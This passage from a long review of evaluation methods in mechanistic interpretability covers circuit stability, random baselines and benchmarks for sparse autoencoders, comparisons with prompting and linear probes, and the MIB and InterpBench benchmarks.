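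| Partial necessity, against connections from the whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Both compiled circuits passed the strict tests, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly hard. The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main text reports a pass, but its appendix reports a failure, with fewer than half of the connections standing out from the random ones.

A pass means different things in different rows. In the last three, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, so a pass is positive evidence for the circuit. In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a pass means only that the researchers found no fault. Too little data makes a pass more likely in these tests, and so does the Bonferroni correction. The induction dataset had only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence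 tests miss real faults. The failures of the IOI and greater-than circuits are therefore more informative than the induction circuit's two passes.

Some circuits also fail by more than others. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful, but only about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit. Overall, the published circuits are much better than random ones but far from ideal.

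### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers often judge the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) automatically. One language model describes each feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether a good score on this test requires a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each: one with random weights throughout, one that kept only the trained word embeddings, and one with Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

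In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the randomised versions as for the trained one, and only the control fell to near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. In many settings, the randomised versions were also close to the trained model on other standard measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations.

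However, features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one word or a handful, even in late layers, whereas later features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. A description such as "the word Tuesday" can get an excellent score, but a network can have a feature like that without learning anything. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks. They cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained networks than in random ones.

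In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature. The team tried three baselines: a frozen random encoder, a frozen random decoder, and a decoder whose directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on four standard measures.

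| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Calling these baselines "random" is a slight exaggeration, because each still learns a great deal. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can adapt to it, and vice versa. In the third baseline, the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Each could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, and a space of 2,304 dimensions has many such directions. The experiment is good evidence against relying on these four measures, but much weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing.

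The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, SAEs of four designs explained about 71% of the variation. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. However, Heap and colleagues used TopK in their main experiments on random networks, so it does not prevent the problem they found.

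### How much do the results vary?

A finding can outperform every null model and still change substantially when the analysis is repeated. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation for circuits. It first measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one sentence at a time. The standard deviation across sentences was often close to half the average effect, and with a popular, faster approximation it often exceeded the average.

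They then searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters, on three tasks including IOI. To see how much the circuits depended on the data, they repeated the search on 100 bootstrapped datasets, each drawn from the original with some examples repeated and others left out. They also tried new examples and paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either.

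| Change to the data | Average overlap | Circuit's answer differs from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.80 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 connections each and an overlap of 0.56, they share 72 connections. The figure for new examples is arguably a better guide to replication, since a second team would probably collect its own data.

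Changing the search settings had larger effects. In one Llama model, two circuits for the greater-than task had 10 and 28 connections and shared only 3, although each gave the same answer as the full model about 80% of the time. For IOI, one pair shared a single connection, but that result means little because the IOI circuits in this model were small (at most 12 connections) and inaccurate, disagreeing with the full model on more than two-thirds of the sentences.

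Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average circuit in their own study would not meet this threshold. They distinguish this instability from non-identifiability because more data could reduce instability but not non-identifiability. Their measure gives every connection equal weight, so a circuit with a stable core could still get a low score.

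Automated scores for SAE features turn out to be even less stable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They tested four scoring methods on two language models. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

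ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Values below 0.5 are usually considered poor. When only the random draw changed, no method scored above 0.35 on either model, and two scored around zero. For three of the four methods, the ten best features from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Researchers use these scores to compare SAE designs, but the design had little effect on them. For one method on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7%.

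Averages over many features were much steadier. One method's average ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four sources of text. Heap and colleagues mainly used the scoring method that van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable under every change. But Heap and colleagues based their conclusion on averages, so it is less vulnerable than a claim that one particular feature is interpretable.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring features several times with new random examples before comparing designs. If the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts, researchers should treat the scores with caution. The study used a single scoring model and one layer of each network, and it covered only whether the scores are consistent, not whether they measure interpretability.

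### One model or many?

If a researcher tests a circuit in GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences, the p-value can support a conclusion about other sentences of the same kind, but not about other language models, because only one model was tested. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for generalizing from one model to others. Models differ in their architecture, training data and random starting weights, and nobody knows what a representative sample would look like.

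It is unclear what it means for two models to have the same circuit. Attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect the third head in a layer to do the same job in both models. Trott proposes five ways components of different models can correspond. They may perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

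Trott applied two of these, timing and depth, to heads that attend to the previous word, using Pythia models in four sizes with nine random seeds for each. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous word. In larger models, the heads emerged somewhat earlier and became stronger. Their depth was less consistent than their timing, so "Pythia models develop such a head after about 2 billion tokens" is a safer generalisation than "the head is in layer 3".

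The 36 models are a narrow population, since they all had the same training data and closely related architectures. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. Still, the study based its claim on far more models than much circuit research, which uses only one.

### Six reporting steps and what they cost

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines most of these precautions in a workflow for researchers who want to claim an explanation is correct:

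1. Specify the behaviour and the inputs, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains in the best explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and if several, report them all.
4. Report uncertainty, for example by bootstrapping or by varying seeds, datasets and settings.
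5. Test the claim against explicit null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, which assumptions it needs, and which alternatives remain.

The paper exempts exploratory work and treats its mathematical notation as optional. The third step is the hardest because no one knows how to list every circuit that fits a large network, and the paper leaves the general problem to future research. A team could instead report the different circuits it found and say that there may be more.

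The dead salmon paper argues that the remaining steps take little compute. Researchers don't have to retrain the network, bootstrapping can reuse saved activations, and a null model made by rotating activations or shuffling labels needs at most one extra run of the network. The paper adds that 20 null models are enough to reach the 5% significance level.

This is fair for a single test of a probe but too optimistic for SAEs, because the researcher has to train a new SAE on every randomised network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each SAE, so even 19 null models would take more than nine days on one processor. They ran their main comparison with three random seeds, which is enough to show that the scores are close, but three null models cannot produce a p-value below 0.25. Testing many components takes even more computation, unless the researcher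 uses one of the less computationally demanding corrections.

### What a significant result leaves open

A small p-value does not mean a large effect. In the independence test, Shi and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.000 for the greater-than circuit, the strongest rejection of the four, but their measure of dependence also rounded to 0.000. The scale of that measure depends on technical settings, so a reader cannot tell whether the network retained an important part of the mechanism or only a trace.

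More than one explanation can pass a significance test. The two dissimilar IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found would presumably both beat random circuits of the same size easily, so the sufficiency test would give no reason to prefer either one.

A score may not measure what the claim is about. For example, a probe that beats every null model still does not show that the network uses the property the probe detects. The choice of random comparison can also mislead, as it did when Mahale's largest random sets of connections all led to the same claim. Defenders of qualitative research object that even a precise metric can be meaningless.

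Shi and colleagues ran into a problem of this kind with their test of partial necessity, which checks whether knocking out a circuit does more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size. The IOI and greater-than circuits had passed. When the team made the random circuits larger, they found that knocking out either circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This happened when they replaced activations with values from another sentence, but not when they set them to zero. Replacing every activation gives the model's normal output for the other sentence, whereas replacing only some of them can leave a mixture of activations from both sentences that does worse. The damage score partly measured the effect of this mixing, and a p-value calculated from the score could not have revealed the problem.

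## Comparison with simpler methods

A probe can beat every null model and still do worse than a simple method that takes ten minutes to set up. Beating the null models shows that the probe has found something, but not that the probe was needed to find it. Many reformers therefore want researchers to run the best simple alternative on the same task and report both scores. If the task is to make a language model talk about baseball, the simple alternatives are to ask it to (prompting) or to train it a little further on text about baseball (fine-tuning). If the task is to detect whether a text is about baseball, the simple alternatives are to train a linear probe or to ask another language model to read the text.

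### Useful and true are different things

Comparing a method with simpler ones tests whether it is useful, which is separate from whether its explanation is true. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features labelled with the concepts scored 0.695 on average, while a classifier that used only how often each word appeared in the text scored 0.914. Although this classifier detected concepts much better, it didn't use the language model at all, so it can't explain what happens inside the model.

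An explanation can also be correct without being useful. Even if every detail of the IOI circuit were correct, knowing it wouldn't help anyone finish sentences about Mary and John, because GPT-2 small already picks the right name 99% of the time.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates the two questions for this reason. Its example is the dormant route that Makelov and colleagues studied, where a patch changes the answer even though the explanation behind it is false.

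In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that people who want true explanations should still care about baselines, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to check an SAE against. The next best evidence is that the SAE beats baselines on a real task that is hard to fake. This inference is loose in both directions, but if a method does reveal a model's own concepts, it would be odd if that never proved useful.

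### Steering and detection in AxBench

Google DeepMind trained SAEs on its Gemma 2 language models and released them as Gemma Scope. The website Neuronpedia holds automatically written labels for the SAEs' features. AxBench sampled 500 of these labels as concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion-parameter model. For each concept, it gave the methods that learn from examples 72 texts that contained the concept and 72 that did not. The test texts included deliberately misleading ones, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

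Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, takes the average activation on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The result is a direction **w**. To detect the concept, the researcher measures how far a new activation points along **w**. To steer the model, they add a multiple of **w** to the activations while it writes.

For steering, the models answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work in the concept. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

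3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero. The team used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each method and concept, and calculated the scores on the other half.

| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
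| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | n/a | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | n/a |

Prompting was more than five times as good as the SAEs at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that works for detecting a concept does not necessarily work for steering a model toward it.

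The detection test may have been too easy. A language model wrote the texts that contained the concepts, and word counts can pick up the habits of such writing. That would explain why a method that doesn't use the model under study scored nearly as well as the best methods. The steering result is more reliable, but the labels put the SAEs at a disadvantage. If a label is wrong, the other methods still learn the concept from the examples, while the SAE steers with a feature that represents something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels explain at least part of the SAEs' poor result.

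### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for a task on which SAEs should outperform simpler methods. They reasoned that if SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be more reliable than one that uses the raw activations, especially when the training data are poor. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They made the tasks harder in four ways: using as few as two training examples, making one answer rare, flipping up to half of the training labels, and testing on a different kind of text.

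To avoid rewarding SAEs that do well by luck, the team imagined a practitioner who picks from a "quiver" of methods the one with the best score on separate validation data, and only then sees its test score. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes in the quiver. SAE probes are useful if including them improves the practitioner's test scores.

With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Performance did not improve meaningfully when data were scarce or answers were rare. The selection procedure doesn't work when the validation data are misleading, so for wrong labels and unfamiliar text the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probe did not outperform it. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text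 but 0.64 on the French translation, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

SAEs did have one notable success. A single feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical. Logistic regression could also reveal these errors, but the SAE feature was much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

### Detecting harmful requests

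In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test more directly relevant to safety. The task was to detect users who ask a chat model for something harmful, even when the request contains a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past the model's refusals. They chose it because other people cared about it, they could measure success objectively, and they expected SAEs to have an advantage. A linear probe can rely on any accidental pattern in the training data, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so. They therefore predicted that SAE probes would generalize better to new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks.

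Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, scoring above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. Those with about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Further training of the SAEs on chat text closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar data, by up to 0.048, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

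SAEs did help find flaws in the data. An SAE feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have relied on that difference instead of detecting harm. The team removed this and similar flaws before training any of the probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. The team suspects it could have found the flaws by other means, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

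Smith and colleagues were cautious about drawing conclusions from a single failure, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could do worse than a simpler method. They were more worried by the pattern across several studies. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform simpler methods. The team put fundamental SAE research aside and later changed its research strategy more broadly.

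### What makes a comparison fair

These studies suggest four conditions for a fair comparison, and each of them can change the result.

Methods being compared should learn from the same data. In AxBench, most of the methods compared with the SAE learned from 144 labelled texts per concept, while the SAE had only an automatic label. Using the same texts to choose the SAE feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap to difference in means. Most of the SAE's apparent weakness in detection therefore came from the choice of feature, but the extra data did not improve steering.

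Baselines should also have access to the same information as the methods they are compared with. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. The SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against a baseline that used only the last token's activations. The win rate fell to 8.7% when the team added a baseline that could also use the whole text and chose between the versions using validation data. Anthropic's baseline had also covered the whole text, but it took the maximum of each raw activation value, which works badly because single raw values rarely mean anything alone.

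That example also shows why each method needs equal tuning. Researchers know their own method best and want it to succeed, so they are likely to stop improving the baseline as soon as it loses. A LessWrong post about the 113-dataset study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, admits that the researchers "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which vanished whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Unequal tuning can also favor the baseline. The researchers used five kinds of baseline probe but only one kind of SAE probe, and they say that more work on SAE probes might change the outcome.

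Finally, researchers should choose the task before they know which method performs best on it, because almost any method will come out ahead on a few tasks if enough are tried. Smith and colleagues explained their choice of task and what they had expected, which makes their negative result more informative than one on a task nobody thought suitable. A pre-registered plan could record the task, the baselines and the tuning budget.

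Even when all four conditions hold, researchers still have to decide which simple method is the relevant comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) say in *Steering LLMs?* that comparing against prompting can seem unfair because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This objection is weak if the aim is to control a chat model, since anyone who wants control can use a prompt. It is stronger if the aim is to check whether a feature's label is correct, because prompting a model to discuss baseball reveals nothing about what a particular feature does.

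### What the 2026 results changed

Jørgensen and Hansen then produced the best SAE steering result so far among these comparisons. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B that were active in posts with a particular tag. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum, discarding rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. On AxBench's scoring, steering with these features came close to LoRA on several forums, far above the SAE scores in the original benchmark, though prompting was still better.

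The result corrects AxBench, but it answers a different question. AxBench tested whether an SAE could steer towards a given concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether an SAE's clearest features could steer. They also took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts and layers. They reran prompting on their own concepts, and its scores rose too, perhaps because the concepts were simpler. It seems that well-labelled SAE features steer much better than AxBench suggested, but that nobody can count on finding one for a concept chosen in advance.

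Other results from 2026 mostly confirm the earlier pattern. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, where difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two scores came from different layers, so they do not attribute the whole gap to the SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known features. Linear probes detected active features with an F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. However, each probe was trained on labelled examples of its feature, while the SAEs were trained without labels.

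SAEs can compare better with baselines that also use no labels. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with a score of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the tests for that task. But principal component analysis, which needs no labels, merged two kinds of detector activity into one direction, and the SAE separated them. A probe therefore suits a physicist who already knows what to look for, and an SAE may be more useful to one who doesn't, although Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines are a reason to check how much of that benefit comes from training.

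### The case for actionable research

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the whole field to adopt the demand. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that guide decisions for purposes outside interpretability, such as making a model safer or helping a doctor decide when to trust it. They rate work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action works.

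Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. A sparse autoencoder that steers a model better than earlier ones may still steer it worse than a prompt does. They want researchers to include prompting and fine-tuning among the baselines, check that an intervention leaves other abilities intact, and test explanations meant for users on users. The IOI paper falls at the low end of both scales, but they say that such exploratory work is essential and that not every paper has to be actionable.

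Their evidence that the field falls short includes reviews from a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. This is a weak measure of the problem. Counting a paper after a single complaint pushes the figure up, but people who submit to a workshop on this theme presumably think their work is actionable, so the share across the field could be much higher. The figure also doesn't measure how many papers included a strong baseline.

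Orgad and colleagues add that practical success is evidence that an insight reflects the model's real behaviour. This is true only if the success depended on the insight. AxBench's word counter, for example, succeeded without any insight into the model. To support an explanation with a practical result, researchers should show that the same intervention fails when it is based on a wrong explanation, for example by steering with a feature that has a different label.

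### Do young methods need more time?

A new method has had little tuning and few users, while the methods it is compared with may have had decades of both. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end and that reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. He worries about steering people away from what may turn out to be an important subject. Potts also co-wrote AxBench, so he is unlikely to be trying to avoid comparisons. His examples are all fields that recovered, though, and examples of fields that never did would make early dismissal look wiser.

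In a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptical participant accepted what he called "industrial policy" for the field, meaning support for work that seems promising but cannot yet compete, though he said the final comparison still matters. He wanted any line of research to have either a task on which it improves over time or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful, and he was concerned about work with neither. Potts takes a similar view, since he wants the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models.

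This seems the right compromise, but it works only if someone keeps measuring progress, because otherwise a method can be excused as new indefinitely. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. That is a short period, and the designers were mostly trying to improve other things, such as reconstruction. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that SAEs were quickly catching up.

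The baselines also improve. In AxBench, the average steering score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE score stayed at about 0.16 to 0.17. Better models follow instructions better, so a steering method that improves slowly could fall further behind prompting each year. Supporters of a new method could say in advance how much of the gap they expect to close, on which task and by when.

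## Shared benchmarks for interpretability methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scores that researchers use to compare methods. They can compare a steering method with a prompt on a task that anyone can score. Comparing two methods meant to find the circuit behind a behaviour is harder, because nobody knows the right circuit. People can label photographs for an image-recognition benchmark, but in interpretability somebody first has to find a substitute for the correct answers.

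Early evaluations used circuits that people had worked out by hand, such as Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. These evaluations can't show that a new method is more accurate than the manual analysis, because if the method finds a real component that the analysis missed, the evaluation counts it as an error.

### Networks with a known mechanism

One solution is to compile the network from a known program. A tool called Tracr does this for transformers, the type of network behind language models. But most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and the network uses only a small part of its capacity for the task. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on networks trained in the ordinary way.

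Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with a known circuit that otherwise look like trained ones. They started from a compiled network and assigned each of its parts to a part of a new, untrained network. They then trained the new network to do three things at once:

- give the right answers;
- respond as the compiled network does when the researchers copy the activations of matching parts from one input's run into another's;
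- keep its answer unchanged when they make the same kind of swap in parts that have no role in the circuit.

They added the third requirement. Without it, parts outside the supposed circuit still affected the output, so the answer key would have been wrong. The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

They tested five search methods on 16 of the networks and scored each by how reliably it ranked connections in the true circuit above those outside it. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), which learns which parts of a network it can switch off. The two had looked about equally good in an earlier evaluation that relied partly on hand-made circuits. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from attribution patching with integrated gradients, a faster method that estimates the effect of each patch from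 the network's gradients instead of running each patch.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on these simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones. But they also report that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. A method that relies on gradients might therefore do badly on these networks and still work on an ordinary model. Some parts outside the circuit also changed the output when the team set them to zero, so even in networks built to have a known circuit, which parts appear to matter depends somewhat on how one disables them. Since each network does a single small task, the collection can't test SAEs, which need many features to separate.

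### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods mainly on real language models, where there are no known correct answers to check the results against. The benchmark has two tracks.

| | Circuit localisation | Causal variable localisation |
|---|---|---|
| What a method has to find | The components and connections that matter most for a task | Where a model stores one variable, such as whether to carry the one in a sum |
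| What researchers submit | Circuits of nine sizes, or an importance score for every connection | A map from activations to features, its inverse, and a list of the features that hold the variable |
| Score | Faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
| Tasks | IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions | The same four, plus facts about cities |

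The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The circuit track adds a fifth model, from InterpBench. Of the four shared tasks, Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because many researchers had studied them, and the other two because few had. They use a model for a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right. Part of the test data is private, and the private IOI sentences use names that do not appear in the public ones.

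To score a circuit *C*, the benchmark's software keeps the circuit's activations and replaces all the others with activations from a counterfactual input, a similar prompt with a different right answer. Let *m* be the logit difference between the original right answer and the counterfactual one. If *N* is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything replaced, then

*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)]

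A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than one with no connections, and 1 means that its output favors the right answer as strongly as the full model's does. Any single circuit size would be arbitrary, so the software calculates *f* for nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, and plots a curve.

Two numbers summarise the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. CPR suits researchers looking for the parts that help the model succeed, while CMD suits those trying to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

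In the circuit track, attribution patching with integrated gradients outperformed most other methods, and choosing individual connections worked better than choosing whole components. In the other track, distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled examples, generally performed best. SAE features were no better than the model's own neurons, except for one variable in Gemma-2, a city's continent.

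Mueller and colleagues say that these results increase their confidence that the field has made real progress. The results do show that some methods score much better than others, but this counts as progress only if a better score means a truer explanation. The InterpBench model offers a way to check. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the scores for both kinds of test:

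| Method | IOI in GPT-2 small (CMD, 0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching with averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with counterfactuals | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

All four methods easily beat the random ranking on both tests. But the version based on averages, which did by far the worst of the four on IOI, recovered the known circuit slightly better than two of the others. One tiny network is weak evidence, and the gaps in the last column may be noise. Still, the intervention score seems more useful for identifying bad methods than for ranking good ones.

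### A high score for an incomplete circuit

For example, suppose a model has ten connections. Two form a main route that carries the correct name, and two form a backup route that is inactive unless the main route is disabled. The other six have no effect on the task. The full model's logit difference is 4. Replacing all activations with counterfactual ones changes it to −4, because the main route then carries the other name. So *f* = (*m* + 4)/8.

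If a circuit contains only half of the main route, the replaced half delivers the wrong name, so *m* is −4 and *f* is 0. If it contains the whole main route, *m* is 4 and *f* is 1. Including the backup in the circuit changes neither value, because the backup was inactive in both runs.

A method ranks the ten connections, and we compute *f* for the circuit made of its top connection, the circuit made of its top two, and so on up to all ten. The CPR is the average of these ten values, and the CMD is their average distance from 1.

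| Order of the ranking | *f* for sizes 1, 2, 3 and above | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route, backup, the rest | 0, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Main route, the rest, backup | 0, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Half the main route, half the backup, the other halves, the rest | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A method that ranks the backup last scores the same as one that ranks it right after the main route, and both score better than a method that treats the two routes as equally important. The two-connection circuit has a perfect *f*, but anyone who trusted it would wrongly predict that disabling the main route destroys the behaviour. This is roughly what happened with the name movers in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would expose the missing route, but neither of MIB's circuit scores includes such a test.

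CPR can also go up when a circuit has stopped behaving like the model. If a circuit leaves out a component that pushes towards the wrong name, its logit difference might rise to 6, which makes *f* = 10/8 = 1.25. On IOI in Gemma-2, attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs had a CPR of 3.20, while a circuit that matched the model at every size would get about 1. The same method's CMD was only 0.04, so the two scores must describe different circuits.

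### Ten entries to the shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language-processing networks, turned MIB into an open contest in 2025. According to the *Shared Task* call, the organisers released the data on 14 May and set a 1 August deadline for results. Of the four teams that entered, three submitted a total of eight methods for finding circuits, and one submitted two for finding variables. The workshop received 99 submissions overall that year (BlackboxNLP, 2025).

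The circuit track had 11 combinations of task and language model. One team has scores for nine of them, and the other two teams have scores for three each. The short time frame of eleven weeks and the expensive hardware needed for the larger models may explain both the low turnout and the gaps in the results.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. The team with the best CPR scores averaged the rankings of several existing methods. The team with the best CMD scores resampled its training data and threw out connections whose estimated effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. This slightly supports the statistical reformers, since checking for instability improved the method as well as the reporting. There was little left to gain on IOI, though, where the best CMD in GPT-2 small went from 0.03 to 0.02. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the resampling method scored 0.45,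 much worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching.

The gains were larger for causal variables. In Llama-3.1, accuracy averaged over layers rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Both new methods added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search. This makes the theorem of Sutter and colleagues a practical concern, because a flexible enough map can find a variable that the model does not contain. Arad and colleagues raise this concern themselves and ask for more controls. The more flexible method did no better than the simpler one on facts about cities, which is mildly reassuring. Running both methods on a copy of Llama with random weights would be a more direct check.

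Arad and colleagues kept the leaderboard open after the workshop, but it is unclear how many methods have been added since. Papers outside the contest have also used MIB. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested an attribution method on Llama-3.1 and compared it with other methods using the scores published in the original benchmark paper. The method had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) used MIB's prompts and both of its circuit metrics, reran the competing methods, and reported results comparable to theirs. In 2026, BlackboxNLP introduced a Reproducibility Challenge, which invited researchers to recheck published results and included benchmarking among its themes.

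### Eight scores for sparse autoencoders

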